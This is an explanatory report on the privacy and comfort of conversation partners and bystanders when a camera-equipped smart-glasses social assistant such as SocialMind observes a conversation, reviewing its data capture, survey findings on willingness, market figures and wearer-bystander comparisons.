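# Privacy and comfort when a wearable assistant with a camera observes a conversation

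## What does an assistant that watches a conversation capture, and from whom?

Smart glasses are spectacles with a small computer in the frame. Most current models carry a camera, several microphones and speakers near the ears, and some also show text in the lens. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them to attempts by Vuzix and Google between 2010 and 2015 to fit all the functions of a smartphone into glasses, which never reached a wide public. Makers then built separate products for filming, display and audio. Since 2023 they have been recombining these functions around multimodal AI models, which take in images and sound as well as text and reply in ordinary language.

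A social assistant is software that follows a live conversation through a wearable device, such as glasses, and advises the wearer as they talk. It might suggest a reply, remind the wearer of a colleague's name, or point out that the other person looks confused. Developers intend these assistants for people who freeze in front of a manager or a professor, and some hope to later serve people with social anxiety disorder or autism.

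Three parties are involved. The wearer has the device on and receives the advice. The conversation partner is the person the wearer is talking to. The assistant observes the partner on purpose, because advice about a conversation needs information about both sides. A bystander is anyone else within range of the camera or microphone, such as a stranger at the next table. "Non-wearers" covers both partners and bystanders.

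People tend to lump capture, recording and inference together as "recording". Capture happens when a sensor takes in an image or a sound, even if the device discards it a moment later. Recording happens when the device saves that image or sound. Inference is what software concludes from the capture, such as a name, a mood or a gesture. A pair of glasses can capture a face, infer that the person is confused, delete the picture and keep the word "confused". The wearer could then truthfully say "I wasn't recording you" without mentioning the saved inference, which the conversation partner might mind most.

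### SocialMind, step by step

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe such an assistant in detail in *SocialMind*, a project of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Columbia University posted in December 2024. They present it as the first system to offer unprompted advice during live, face-to-face conversation. It runs on the RayNeo X2, a commercial pair of augmented-reality (AR) glasses, which lay text or images over the wearer's view. The glasses have a front-facing camera, three microphones and a display for each eye. The wearer sees a few bullet points and a sample sentence, 70 words at most, and the text can change every three seconds.

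In one of the paper's simulated examples, the wearer is chatting with a professor at a conference. SocialMind advises the wearer to move back slightly to a more comfortable distance and bring up a shared interest, and it suggests a line to say about the AI talks. One turn later, it labels the professor as confused and advises the wearer to explain.

The software needs to know a lot about the situation. The wearer can describe it beforehand ("I am meeting a senior professor in a conference break and want to introduce my research"), and a language model extracts the relationship, formality, place and purpose. If the wearer types nothing, the camera photographs the surroundings and the software compares the image with stored pictures of conference venues, meeting rooms and restaurants. The software gets the rest of its information from the conversation.

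| What the glasses take in | What the software concludes | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Face, as a mesh of points | Confusion, frowning, happiness, sadness, anger or a neutral look | Partner |
| Head and hand movements | Nodding, shaking the head, spreading the hands, thumbs up | Partner |
| Space between the two people | Proper, too close or too far | Both |
| Speech | What each person said, what the partner is about to say, each person's interests and background | Both |
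| Vibration of the frame | Whether the wearer is the one speaking | Wearer |
| Image of the place | Office, restaurant, open area or conference break | Anyone in view |
| Face, for matching | Whether the two have met before, and which notes to load | Partner |

A software toolkit called MediaPipe turns each camera image into points that trace the face and hands. Small specialised models then sort the patterns of points into the face and hand categories in the table. Both stages run on the glasses, and a language model writes the advice.

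The vibration row is the only one that concerns the wearer alone. When the wearer talks, the frame shakes slightly, and SocialMind attributes the speech to the wearer if the energy of that shaking between 3 and 10 hertz exceeds a set threshold. Yang and colleagues rejected voiceprints because users would have to enrol their voices and because attackers can imitate a voice with synthetic speech. Microsoft had by then closed its own speaker-recognition service. The vibration method also had a 12.1% higher success rate than one based on loudness, which goes wrong whenever the partner talks as loudly as the wearer.

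Most of the data in the table comes from the partner. The camera points outward, so SocialMind classifies the partner's face into one of six expressions but doesn't classify the wearer's. Yang and colleagues would like to add the wearer's expressions, but say the extra cameras would make the glasses too heavy for daily use. The system makes no use of bystanders, though a camera pointed at a professor in a crowded foyer also captures part of the crowd.

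SocialMind caps its face and body tracking at three frames a second to save power, so a ten-minute talk produces at most 1,800 frames. While the partner is in mid-sentence, the glasses also pass on the unfinished words every two seconds, so that the language model can start inferring the partner's meaning before the sentence ends. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, each instalment is about five words long, and a partner who talked for the full ten minutes would generate 300 of them.

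Anyone who listens politely for ten minutes gets more than 1,800 glimpses of a face. But software can label each glimpse, and the labels take little space to store and are easy to search.

SocialMind keeps its records as text. After a conversation ends, a language model reviews what both people said and writes notes on their interests, experiences and backgrounds, which the system files by person. In one example, the partner mentions two dogs and a recent trip to see *The Batman*, and the system records both. At the next meeting, it matches the partner's face, loads the notes, and suggests that the wearer talk about pets or mention a recent film. The system merges new notes that repeat old ones and replaces old notes that new ones contradict. It also keeps a separate record of past remarks by both people, the partner's nonverbal cues and the advice that followed, so it can reuse the advice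 when somebody says nearly the same thing again.

The partner does not know that the file exists, and Yang and colleagues describe no way for the partner to read or correct it. Most people would find it charming if a friend remembered their dogs, but they would know that friend had been listening. SocialMind will not use a face to search for somebody's social network pages, but that is a decision about this one system, and nothing in the hardware would prevent another system from doing so. *AR Secretary Agent (2025)*, which describes a memory aid for AR glasses, notes that face recognition has become efficient and can work without the subject's awareness.

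### Why a microphone is not enough for the designers

An assistant that only listened could still suggest replies, and it would capture much less than one with a camera. Designers want the camera because a transcript misses nonverbal cues. A "yes" with a frown calls for a different answer from a "yes" with a nod, but both look the same in a transcript. In a questionnaire that Yang and colleagues gave to 60 people before building their system, nearly 80% said they notice facial expressions in conversation, 65% tone of voice, 38.3% personal distance and 31.7% gestures.

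Those figures only partly support using a camera. SocialMind reads expressions, distance and gestures, but it does not classify tone of voice, which a microphone could pick up. Twice as many respondents notice tone of voice as notice gestures.

Two further reasons for using a camera are identity and timing. The designers had ruled out voiceprints, so they used the face to find the right file. An assistant has to judge when to speak up as well as what to suggest. *EgoSocial (2025)*, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can tell when to step into a conversation, defines eight cues from sound and vision for this judgment. Its detection method uses who is talking, how close people stand, and eye contact, which a microphone can't capture.

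Still, there is little evidence that the camera improves the advice. Yang and colleagues compared SocialMind with a version that had no access to nonverbal cues, and the full version scored 35.7% higher on "nonverbal cues utilization". This was a simulation in which two language models played the wearer and the partner. At each turn, a program picked the partner's expression, gesture or distance at random from a list, so the comparison did not test whether a camera could detect these cues. A third model then scored the advice on whether it took nonverbal cues into account, so a version without them could hardly have scored well. The system's later trial with 20 volunteers had no group that used it with the camera off.

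So the argument for the camera rests mostly on what psychologists know about human communication and the designers' reasonable guess that software can use it. *ChatAR (2025)*, which also combines AR with a language model to support conversation, leaves the partner's nonverbal cues to future work. Designers can evidently build this kind of tool without reading faces, and none of these studies measured what the wearer loses as a result.

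### A raised phone and a pair of glasses

People have learned to live with phone cameras, partly because filming with a phone takes a visible movement. Someone lifts the phone, points it and later puts it down, so people nearby can tell roughly when the filming started, what it was aimed at and when it stopped. They can step aside or object.

Glasses remove most of those signs. The camera points wherever the wearer faces, so in a conversation, filming the partner looks the same as paying attention to them. The wearer doesn't lift or lower a device to film either, and may have put the glasses on hours earlier. An always-on device captures continuously without waiting for a command, so there is no decision to record that anyone could notice. The wearer of SocialMind can switch it on by hand to save battery, but to the partner, a conversation looks the same whether or not the system is running.

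Tussa and Heredia (2026), in *The Pen*, tried to bring back some of the signs that show when a device is in use. They built a pen-shaped device, worn behind the ear, with a camera, a microphone and a speaker. The user puts it on for one task and takes it off afterwards. Pressing it takes a photo, holding the press starts a spoken question, and a small vibration confirms what the device is doing. Six people tried it for 12 to 30 minutes each while reading or working at a whiteboard. They felt that taking it off definitely stopped the system's involvement, but putting it on did not mark the beginning well. One participant felt that a session had begun only after pressing the device.

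The study supports only limited conclusions because it had six participants and two desk tasks, and nobody held a conversation through the device. Even the users, who knew what the device was, could not tell what state it was in just from seeing it on someone's ear. The person opposite has even less information. Participants also reported low comfort with using it in shared settings, partly because others could hear them and partly because of how the public sees wearable cameras. Capturing only on request therefore does not by itself resolve concerns about privacy and comfort.

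"Always-on" can also apply to only part of a device. Yuan and colleagues describe glasses, including the Xiaomi AI Glasses and the RayNeo V4, that pair a main chip with a low-power one. In designs of this type, the low-power chip monitors the microphone for a wake word and tracks movement while the main processor sleeps. By the definitions above, the microphone captures all the time, even though the device may save none of the audio. The camera can be off meanwhile, so the answer to a partner who asks "is it on?" could depend on which sensor they mean.

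The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in a 2004 article and her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, helps explain why people might object to such an assistant. The theory holds that every social setting has its own norms about how information moves, and that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Privacy on this account is not the same as secrecy, and it does not depend on whether a place is public. Describing a flow means specifying whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. If a patient tells a doctor about a drinking problem, the doctor may tell a specialist, but telling the patient's employer the same facts is a breach. Similarly, a professor who mentions her dogs to a student over coffee expects the student to hear it, on the loose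 terms of small talk. An assistant like SocialMind adds software as a recipient, links the remark to her face and brings it up at the next meeting. It also generates information she never sent, such as the label "confused". Nissenbaum presumes that a practice that breaks settled norms is wrong, but allows that it may be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Critics object that this gives custom too much weight. The theory is also hard to apply to glasses in practice, because hardly any customs exist for them yet and researchers have to ask people what the norms are.

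Tussa and Heredia cite Cardea, a 2016 system for protecting people from unwanted photography, whose developers also argued that privacy around cameras depends on context.

### What is on sale, and how it differs from SocialMind

SocialMind is a research prototype, and other groups have since built related systems. Besides the memory aid and conversation projects above, *ProAgent (2025)* describes a general assistant for AR glasses that continuously uses sensors in the glasses and other mobile devices to offer help in daily life without being asked. Research on the glasses themselves has also grown quickly. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) covers 163 papers, nearly all from 2020 onwards, and 103 of them came out in 2024 or later.

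Glasses already on sale do less than SocialMind, which gives advice without being asked. With today's glasses, a wearer would typically have to ask about the person opposite, out loud or by touching the frame. According to *From Seeing to Acting (2026)*, a survey of the field, camera and audio glasses on sale are a practical way to get help on request, but reliable memory across time needs additional technology. The survey lists conversation support among everyday uses, along with translation and finding lost objects.

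Yuan and colleagues list the specifications of 12 representative products released between September 2023 and June 2026, all of which have three to six microphones. Eleven have cameras with published resolutions of 8 to 16 megapixels, while Snap has not disclosed the resolution for its SPECS. SocialMind tracks faces in images of 640 by 480 pixels, about 0.3 megapixels, so any of the eleven can capture far more detail than that system uses. The survey also reports that some glasses already support face recognition and can generate a virtual contact card for the person in view.

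Some makers leave out the camera, including Even Realities, a Chinese company whose glasses reviewers have praised for privacy. A critic named Bell, who told TechNewsWorld that he had investigated the company, says the glasses have four always-listening microphones and send voice recordings to outside firms that the privacy policy does not name. This is one critic's account, but it fits the distinction between cameras and microphones, because removing the camera protects a conversation partner's face without protecting her words.

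EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) report that the company, which makes the Ray-Ban and Oakley models that run Meta's assistant, sold more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025. Omdia's *Global AI glasses shipments reach 8.7 million units* (2026) estimates that Meta accounted for 7.4 million of the 8.7 million units shipped.

Estimates for 2026 agree less well. Omdia counted 4.2 million pairs of AI glasses shipped in the first half of the year, more than double the number a year earlier, with Meta's share above 80%, according to Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1, Meta takes 80% of market* (2026). Another research firm, Counterpoint, estimated that shipments grew by 263% over the same period, more than tripling, according to Tang (2026), in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*. EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026) show its revenue from AI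 glasses almost doubling in the second quarter. Revenue and unit sales can grow at different rates, but this fits Omdia's estimate better.

Sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses grew more slowly in the third quarter than earlier in the year, Reuters reported in KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, and Google was due to launch glasses with its Gemini assistant by the end of 2026. IDC (2026) forecast in June that makers would ship 13.6 million glasses without a display over the full year. Given Omdia's count for the first half, makers would have to ship more than 9 million in the second half to reach that total, which looks ambitious unless the two firms count different products.

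According to Counterpoint, 96% of the smart glasses shipped in the first half of 2026 had no display, and *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026) gives Meta's share of that segment as 94%. SocialMind shows its advice silently in front of the wearer's eyes, which nearly all the glasses people are buying cannot do. They would have to speak the advice into the wearer's ear while the partner was talking. But these millions of devices already have the hardware to capture the conversation, a camera and microphones that face the person opposite.

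## How far does willingness fall when the camera is mentioned?

Yang and colleagues' questionnaire also asked 60 people whether they would talk to someone who was using a social assistant, and 53 (88.3%) said they would. When the researchers raised specific privacy concerns, such as the assistant capturing images during the conversation, only 38 (63.3%) were willing to keep talking. Respondents imagined themselves as the conversation partner both times, so the figures don't measure how they would feel about owning the device.

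Fifteen fewer people were willing after image capture was mentioned, a drop of 25 percentage points. With only 60 respondents, neither share is precise. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fits the answers reasonably well, is about 78% to 94% before the mention and about 51% to 74% after it.

If all 38 people who accepted image capture were among the 53 who said yes at the start, then 15 of the 53 changed their minds, which is more than a quarter. Yang and colleagues report only totals, so more than 15 may have switched to no if some of the seven people who first refused later accepted image capture. Even if all seven did, 22 people would have gone from yes to no, and chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 22 to 7 less than one time in a hundred. The drop is probably real among people like these, but its size is uncertain. If exactly 15 people switched, the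 plausible range is roughly 14 to 36 percentage points.

These 60 people were probably more receptive to social assistants than most people. Only 18.3% said they enjoy interacting with others, and 70% thought instant suggestions during a conversation would be helpful.

The paper's text also doesn't give the exact wording of the question about image capture. Respondents could have pictured a saved photo, a video on the wearer's phone, or what SocialMind does, which is to turn each image into points and labels on the glasses. Anyone who pictured a video and said no was rejecting something SocialMind doesn't do.

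### Two ways to read 63%

Most respondents stayed willing after hearing about the camera, but 22 of the 60, more than a third, would not go on with the conversation. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that privacy concerns "do not significantly deter interest and demand for social assistance technologies".

These respondents answered as conversation partners, so the optimistic reading mistakes their tolerance for demand from wearers. The better evidence of demand is that 70% liked the idea of instant suggestions, though Yang and colleagues do not report whether those people still liked it after considering the camera. Many probably would, since someone can want to use the assistant but dislike talking to someone who is wearing it.

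A social assistant is also only useful if people will talk with its wearer. Suppose a wearer talks with four people in a day, each as likely to be willing as these respondents were. The chance that all four are willing is 61% if nobody mentions the camera and 16% if the wearer does. Wearers who mention the camera should therefore expect regular refusals, while those who don't will get fewer because people can't object to a camera they don't know about. So the developers could be right that people will use the product, even if a third of the people those users talk to would rather leave the conversation if they knew about the camera.

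### The trial with 20 wearers

Yang and colleagues later had 20 volunteers wear the glasses and talk with a partner, either freely or with help from suggestions on the display. In a six-question survey afterwards, about 95% were willing to use the assistant in live conversations, and around 80% were willing to talk to someone else who was using it. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that people prefer an assistant for their own benefit.

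That may be true, but the gap is about three people, too few to rule out chance. The volunteers had also agreed to take part in a trial run by the developers, none had used such a device before, and people tend to be polite about a new device to the team that made it. The question about using the assistant was "Are you willing to use this eyewear social assistant during live social interactions?", followed by "If yes, to what extent?", so people could express degrees of willingness but not of unwillingness.

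The conversations were real, but only the wearers filled in the questionnaire. When they said whether they would talk to another user, they were imagining the situation, as the 60 survey respondents had. The paper gives no answers from the people who sat opposite the glasses and could have described what it was like.

The 80% doesn't show which survey figure is closer to the truth either, because with 20 people its interval runs from about 58% to 92%, which includes both 63% and 88%. Trying the glasses might make people more relaxed or more wary about meeting another wearer, and this trial is too small to show which.

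### Is it the camera or any sensor?

Yang and colleagues report no matching question about sound, so their survey can't show how much of the drop was specific to the camera. Researchers could test this by describing the same assistant to different groups of people as having a camera, only a microphone, or no sensor. No published study appears to have done this for a social assistant, though several come close.

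The largest survey dates from August 2014. *Risk Perceptions for Wearable Devices* (Lee, Egelman and colleagues, 2015) reports the answers of 1,782 American internet users. To keep feelings about Google Glass from affecting the answers, the researchers invented a head-worn computer, the Cubetastic3000, which could capture video, photos, sound and body signals. Each person read six randomly drawn scenarios in which an app on the device learned something about them and shared it without asking. The scenarios covered 72 types of data and four recipients. The researchers counted how many people chose "very upset", the top of a five-point scale.

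Photos and videos made up five of the ten most upsetting types of data, but the ranking depended heavily on what they showed. A video of the person unclothed came top, with 96% very upset, and bank account information, which needs no camera, was almost level with it. A video of someone entering a PIN at a cash machine reached 93%. These examples are very different from a video of a professor's face during a chat about research, and respondents were imagining themselves as the device's owner. On average, 42% were very upset if the data went only to the app's own server, compared with 70% or more if it went to friends, work contacts or the public.

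Interviews suggest that sound can be just as sensitive as images. Gallardo, Choy and colleagues (2023), in *Speculative Privacy Concerns About AR Glasses Data Collection*, asked 21 users of AR technology how comfortable they would be if future glasses collected each of 15 types of data. Most were uncomfortable or had mixed feelings about certain types, including brain waves and two that can identify a person, face images and voiceprints. SocialMind's designers ruled out voiceprints and matched faces instead, but these interviewees would probably have had doubts about either. They were enthusiasts from forums for AR headsets and games like *Pokémon GO*, so they are probably no more nervous than the public.

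People also distinguish between ways of using a microphone. Gao and colleagues describe a device that powers its microphone only while the wearer speaks, although it still picks up anyone who talks over the wearer. In a study with 150 people who watched videos of the device, it scored better than continuous recording on some measures of privacy.

A cruder comparison comes from *Die Zukunft der Consumer Technology* (2026), a report by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association. In its German survey, 68% of people aged 16 and over would like headphones that translate conversations as they happen, but only 43% have worn smart glasses or would like to. The 25-point gap matches SocialMind's only by coincidence. The headphone question was about an attractive function on a familiar device, while the glasses question was about a device most people have never tried.

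Removing the camera may not solve the problem. The same report found that 74% of people consider it rude to keep headphones in during an interaction, such as paying at a till, as do 55% of people who use in-ear headphones themselves. Headphones have no camera, so some of the discomfort with a social assistant may come from the feeling that the other person is only half listening.

People may be more uncomfortable with a camera if they find out about it late. In an experiment reported in *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* (2020), people watched a video from a passerby's viewpoint. Of the 90 who saw someone with a GoPro action camera, 87% said the camera was easy to notice, compared with 16% of the 90 who saw someone wearing camera glasses. The glasses group reported more discomfort, both with a camera that recorded them and with one that only detected people and saved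 nothing. The differences were small (effect sizes of 0.18 and 0.15, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium). SocialMind's respondents were in a similar position if they had agreed to the conversation before hearing about the images.

### National polls in 2025 and 2026

The polls below have far larger and more representative samples than the SocialMind survey, but they cover smart glasses in general, and none covers an assistant that advises the wearer during a conversation.

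Three of the surveys asked people whether they wanted the glasses and what they thought of other people's glasses. Bitkom's *An Smart Glasses scheiden sich die Geister* (2026) gives more German results, collected by phone. Potéreau and Gouttefangeas (2026), in *Les Français et les lunettes connectées*, report an online poll by the firm Toluna Harris for the CNIL, France's data protection regulator. The consumer website Security.org published an online survey of American adults as *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026).

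| Poll | People | Open to the glasses | Uneasy about other people's glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom, Germany, May–June 2026 | 1,164 | 43% have worn a pair or would like to | 76% do not want others to record them with a pair |
| Potéreau and Gouttefangeas, France, January 2026 | 2,128 | 36% would like to own a pair | 86% would mind if a wearer filmed or photographed them without telling them |
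| *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics*, US, July 2026 | 1,096 | 25% of non-owners are at least slightly likely to buy within a year | 72% are at least somewhat worried about secret recording in public |

Unease is widespread in all three countries. In Germany and France, the share of people who want the glasses and the share who object to facing them add up to more than 100%, so some people must belong to both groups. At least 19% of Germans have worn or would like to wear smart glasses and don't want others to record them with a pair. At least 22% of French adults want a pair and would mind if somebody secretly filmed them with one. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two positions more directly with a survey of 525 wearers and bystanders.

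None of these polls repeats SocialMind's drop, though, because none asked people the same question with and without the camera. Subtracting the share who don't object to recording from the share open to the glasses isn't good evidence for the size of the drop either. It gives a gap of about 19 points in Germany and 23 in France, close to SocialMind's 25, but no gap in the US, where 25% might buy the glasses and 28% aren't worried.

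The French and American questions were also about secret filming, which most people would dislike with any device, whereas a conversation partner who has heard about the camera knows they might be filmed. The closest result to a refusal in these polls comes from Germany, where 62% would not let someone wearing smart glasses into their home. That is much higher than the 37% in SocialMind's survey who would have ended the conversation, but people expect more privacy at home than over coffee at a conference.

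In France, Potéreau and Gouttefangeas asked people to pick up to three reactions to being near a wearer in public. The most common were "wary" (41%), "curious" (30%) and "ill at ease" (24%), and 58% chose at least one negative reaction. When Snapchat announced sunglasses with a camera a decade ago, 55% of American women and 39% of men would not have felt comfortable around a stranger wearing them, according to YouGov's *New data finds that nearly half of US adults wouldn't be comfortable*. For women, the figure was 40% even if the wearer was a friend.

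In the July survey, 72% of Americans were worried about secret recording, but only 8% said that smart glasses had changed how they behave in public. Only about 5% of adults own a pair, so many people have probably never knowingly met a wearer, and the low figure doesn't show that they would stay calm in front of one.

### How question order and wording could create part of the drop

People's answers to a survey question depend partly on what the question brings to mind, and the French poll shows how strong this effect can be. Toluna Harris asked people who had heard of smart glasses what the words brought to mind, and 2% mentioned privacy or intrusion and 4% mentioned a camera. Later, 67% of the whole sample agreed with a statement that the glasses pose a privacy problem, which gave filming without consent and surveillance as examples. Neither figure measures the actual level of concern.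 People asked for first impressions give answers like "artificial intelligence", and some people who had never thought about privacy will agree with a ready-made statement about it.

How a survey describes the glasses also matters. Bitkom's interviewers asked about glasses "that can play back virtual or spoken content" and didn't mention a camera. YouGov (2025) asked nearly 8,000 British adults about eyewear that displays information and handles phone calls and audio, also without mentioning a camera, and about 22% were interested in buying and using a pair. Toluna Harris told its French respondents about the cameras and microphones before asking whether they wanted the glasses, and 36% did. The British figure was lower even though YouGov didn't mention a camera, so differences between countries, and between "buying and using" and "would like", evidently matter at least as much as mentioning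 the camera.

In SocialMind's survey, each respondent probably answered both questions within a few minutes, which could have exaggerated the drop. Mentioning image capture without the benefits a real wearer might explain makes it more prominent than it would be in a conversation. Asking nearly the same question again also suggests to respondents that the researchers expect a different answer.

But some features of the survey may have hidden part of the drop. People like to be consistent, so some who had just said yes may have said it again. They also had to say whether they would continue a conversation, and breaking one off is awkward, especially with a manager or a professor. Someone who would have preferred to avoid the wearer might still put up with the camera for ten minutes. It's hard to tell whether 25 points overstates or understates the drop.

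Some of the drop is also justified, because people who first pictured an assistant without a camera give a better-informed answer once they learn that it has one. In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) and Meta, which sells smart glasses, ran a forum that gave people much more information than a single sentence. The 319 American participants read briefing materials, discussed them in small groups and questioned experts. Opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically choose when to capture something rose from 54.7% before the discussion to 72.7% afterwards.

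This change resembles SocialMind's drop, but it came from different people. Support for such glasses hardly moved, from 18.2% to 16.0%, and most of the new opposition matches a fall in the number of participants who had been in the middle or had no opinion. The forum also covered what people want from their own glasses, and participants made exceptions for some uses, such as helping people with disabilities. Still, a day of balanced briefing should have reduced concern about the camera if that concern came only from leading questions.

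People also raise the issue without being asked. Ma, Govers and colleagues (2026), in *Black Mirror?*, analysed 5,053 comments on social media posts about the Looki L1, a wearable camera that picks out and saves short clips of the wearer's day. Commenters in both English and Chinese worried about covert recording and the consent of bystanders, and some asked whether it was legal. They also worried about how AI might summarise events or infer someone's intentions. The posts had already brought up the camera, though, and people who comment are rarely typical.

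Researchers can test for order effects by shuffling the questions. In *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022), 186 people with and without visual impairments rated their comfort with 12 scenes in which an acquaintance or a stranger used a phone, smart glasses or a security camera, in a private or public place. The order of the scenes made no significant difference. This suggests that order matters little in long lists of similar scenes, but every scene involved a camera, so the study didn't test what happens when a camera is first mentioned partway through.

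To measure the effect of mentioning the camera, researchers would have to ask each person only once. They could randomly assign half the respondents to read a description of the assistant that leaves out the camera and half to read one that explains what the assistant captures, then compare the shares who would talk to the wearer. About 90 people would usually be enough to detect a drop as large as SocialMind's, but detecting a 10-point drop would take more than 400. A third group, reading about an assistant that only listens, would show how much of the drop is due to the camera.

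## Do wearers and the people around them want the same things?

SocialMind's trial questioned only the wearers, but comparing what both sides of a conversation want requires asking both about the same situation. Wang and colleagues did this in a survey of 525 people in mainland China, 232 of whom answered as wearers of camera glasses and 293 as bystanders. They counted anyone in front of the glasses as a bystander, including friends and colleagues the wearer might be talking to.

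Each person in this survey read six short scenes, in varying order, in which somebody records with smart glasses. Wearers imagined doing the recording, and bystanders imagined being in range of it. Nobody wore glasses or met a wearer for the survey. Before the scenes, everyone read an introduction to the technology, with pictures of Ray-Ban and Xiaomi models and an explanation of the recording light. Unlike the people who answered SocialMind's questionnaire, they all knew about the camera before the first question.

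The last column below shows how much more concerned about privacy the bystanders were than the wearers, on a scale from 1 (not concerned at all) to 7 (highly concerned).

| Place | Others present | What the wearer records | Gap in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Travel companions | Scenery | 0.51 |
| Shopping mall | Strangers | A shopping video | 0.72 |
| Meeting room | Colleagues | The meeting, for personal minutes | Not significant |
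| Hospital | Strangers | The way around and the procedures | Not significant |
| Party at home | Friends | The gathering | 0.79 |
| Gym | Strangers | A workout | 0.42 |

Wang and colleagues describe the situations in their survey as combinations of three kinds of place (public, semi-public, and private or sensitive) and two kinds of relationship. But the place changes whenever the relationship does. Friends appear only at the party, so the survey can't show how people would feel about a friend filming them in a gym. The purpose of the recording also changes. The results therefore describe six situations without showing which feature of each made the difference.

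### A modest gap in concern

Across the six scenes, bystanders' average concern was 5.07 and wearers' was 4.59. Both are above the midpoint of 4, so wearers also had some concern. The gap of 0.48 is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small. Excluding ties, a randomly chosen bystander's rating would be higher than a randomly chosen wearer's a little under 60% of the time.

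The two groups also answered different questions. Bystanders rated their concern about their own privacy, and wearers rated their concern about affecting the privacy of the people they recorded. Most people worry more about themselves than about others, so some gap would probably appear with any camera, even if every wearer were considerate.

Only the wearers rated how reasonable it was to record. Their average rating ranged from 5.92 out of 7 on the street with travel companions to 4.17 in the gym. Wang and colleagues count the gym score as approval because it is above the midpoint, but with only 232 people, whose answers varied widely, it can't be distinguished statistically from a neutral 4.

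One of the paper's main conclusions is that wearers see recording as acceptable more or less everywhere, while bystanders' views depend strongly on the situation. The published averages don't support this well. Wearers rated recording 1.75 points less reasonable in the gym than on the street. Bystanders' concern was highest in the gym (5.46) and next highest in the hospital (5.26). Given their overall average of 5.07, no scene can have scored below about 3.9, so their concern varied by about 1.5 points at most. The two scales measure different things, but wearers seem to be at least as sensitive to the situation as bystanders.

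### What people on camera want to know

Wang and colleagues also asked bystanders to rate how much they needed each of ten steps, and wearers to rate how willing they were to provide each one. Five were pieces of information: the purpose of the recording, what it contains, whether anyone will upload or share it, how long the wearer will keep it, and whether AI will analyse it. The other five were protections: telling people about the recording, blurring faces, promising not to share the recording, deleting it automatically after a time, and recording only after people consent.

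Across all six scenes, wearers and bystanders differed significantly on two of the ten items. Bystanders felt a greater need to know whether the recording would be shared than wearers were willing to tell them, and they wanted prior consent more than wearers were willing to ask for it. The groups did not differ significantly overall on the other eight, including whether AI would analyse the recording, the item closest to what a social assistant does. When the researchers averaged each person's answers across the scenes in a separate analysis, the groups did not differ significantly on either the information items or the protections.

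Wearers and bystanders mostly agree about what a considerate wearer would do, but they disagree about particular steps in particular places. The abstract's claim that bystanders "consistently demand stronger information transparency and protective measures than wearers will provide" is therefore too strong.

Wearers and the people around them disagreed most in the gym. The gap was 1.04 points over sharing, 0.98 over what the recording contains, 0.81 over prior consent, 0.71 over being told about the recording and 0.58 over its purpose. The two widest gaps were both over information, because the sharing item asked about being told "whether data will be uploaded, shared, or made public". Wearers could therefore close much of both gaps by saying what they are filming and where it will go. Wang and colleagues instead conclude that people on camera mainly lack control, and that telling them more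 addresses a secondary need.

These gaps also depend on subtracting wearers' willingness scores from bystanders' need scores, which are on different scales. If a bystander scores 6 ("strongly needs") and a wearer scores 5 (fairly willing to provide it), the gap is one point, but the bystander would probably get what she asked for. The survey doesn't show how many wearers would refuse.

The gym is also where wearers' willingness to act fell furthest short of what bystanders wanted, even though their concern there was about 5 out of 7, higher than their average. Wearers strongly supported protecting others in general, averaging 5.98 out of 7 on two statements saying that they should get consent before recording and would stop or adjust if people objected. Agreeing with these statements is easier than interrupting a workout to ask a room full of strangers for consent.

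Wearers also have their own privacy to protect, because the glasses go wherever they go. In *Don't record my private pARts*, Abraham, Khamis and McGill surveyed people about when they would want the sensors on their own AR headsets to stay off. In those situations, the wearer's own preference could also protect the people around her.

### Friends may worry more than the wearer thinks

For a social assistant, scenes with friends and colleagues matter more than scenes at the mall or the gym, because most conversations long enough to need advice are with people the wearer already knows or will meet again. SocialMind's notes about a person also become useful only at the second meeting.

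The gap in concern between wearers and bystanders was widest at the party among friends, at 0.79 points. Both groups were less worried there than in the gym, but wearers' concern fell by 0.37 points more than bystanders'. Wearers seem to relax among friends more than their friends do. A researcher the team later interviewed shared the wearers' view, saying that filming among friends was no big deal.

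The guests might worry because of who would see the recording. A stranger's video of a gym probably reaches nobody who knows the people in it, but a video of a party circulates among people who know everyone there. Lee and colleagues' respondents also minded data going to friends and work contacts far more than data going only to the app's server. A wearer may feel reassured that everyone present is a friend, even though that may be why the guests are concerned.

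A survey from the University of Glasgow and partner institutions separates relationship from the rest of the situation more cleanly. O'Hagan, Saeghe and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality*, described 11 things that an AR headset might do to or near a person, from using its camera to estimating emotions. For each one, 102 respondents said what rule should apply if the user was a close friend, a friend, a familiar stranger, a stranger, or a stranger with accessibility needs. They could choose among four rules:

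- always allowed
- allowed unless the bystander withdraws consent
- forbidden unless the headset asks and the bystander agrees
- always forbidden

People's relationship to the wearer had a large effect on their answers, and the effect was similar whatever the headset was doing. They gave friends more freedom than strangers, with no significant difference between friends and close friends. Even so, most chose one of the two middle rules, so they wanted a say. More than 80% wanted to forbid a stranger's headset from estimating their emotions, likes or mental processes, either outright or unless they agreed.

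This is compatible with the party result, because the two findings concern different things. O'Hagan and colleagues' respondents trusted friends more when deciding what to allow. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between a wearer's concern and that of the people around them was widest among friends. Someone can let a friend film by default, expect the friend to stop when asked, and still worry more than the friend realises. Permission also depends on what the device does. One of O'Hagan and colleagues' respondents wrote, about features that infer a person's identity, characteristics or state of mind, that she would be "pretty horrified to find out that a friend was using this".

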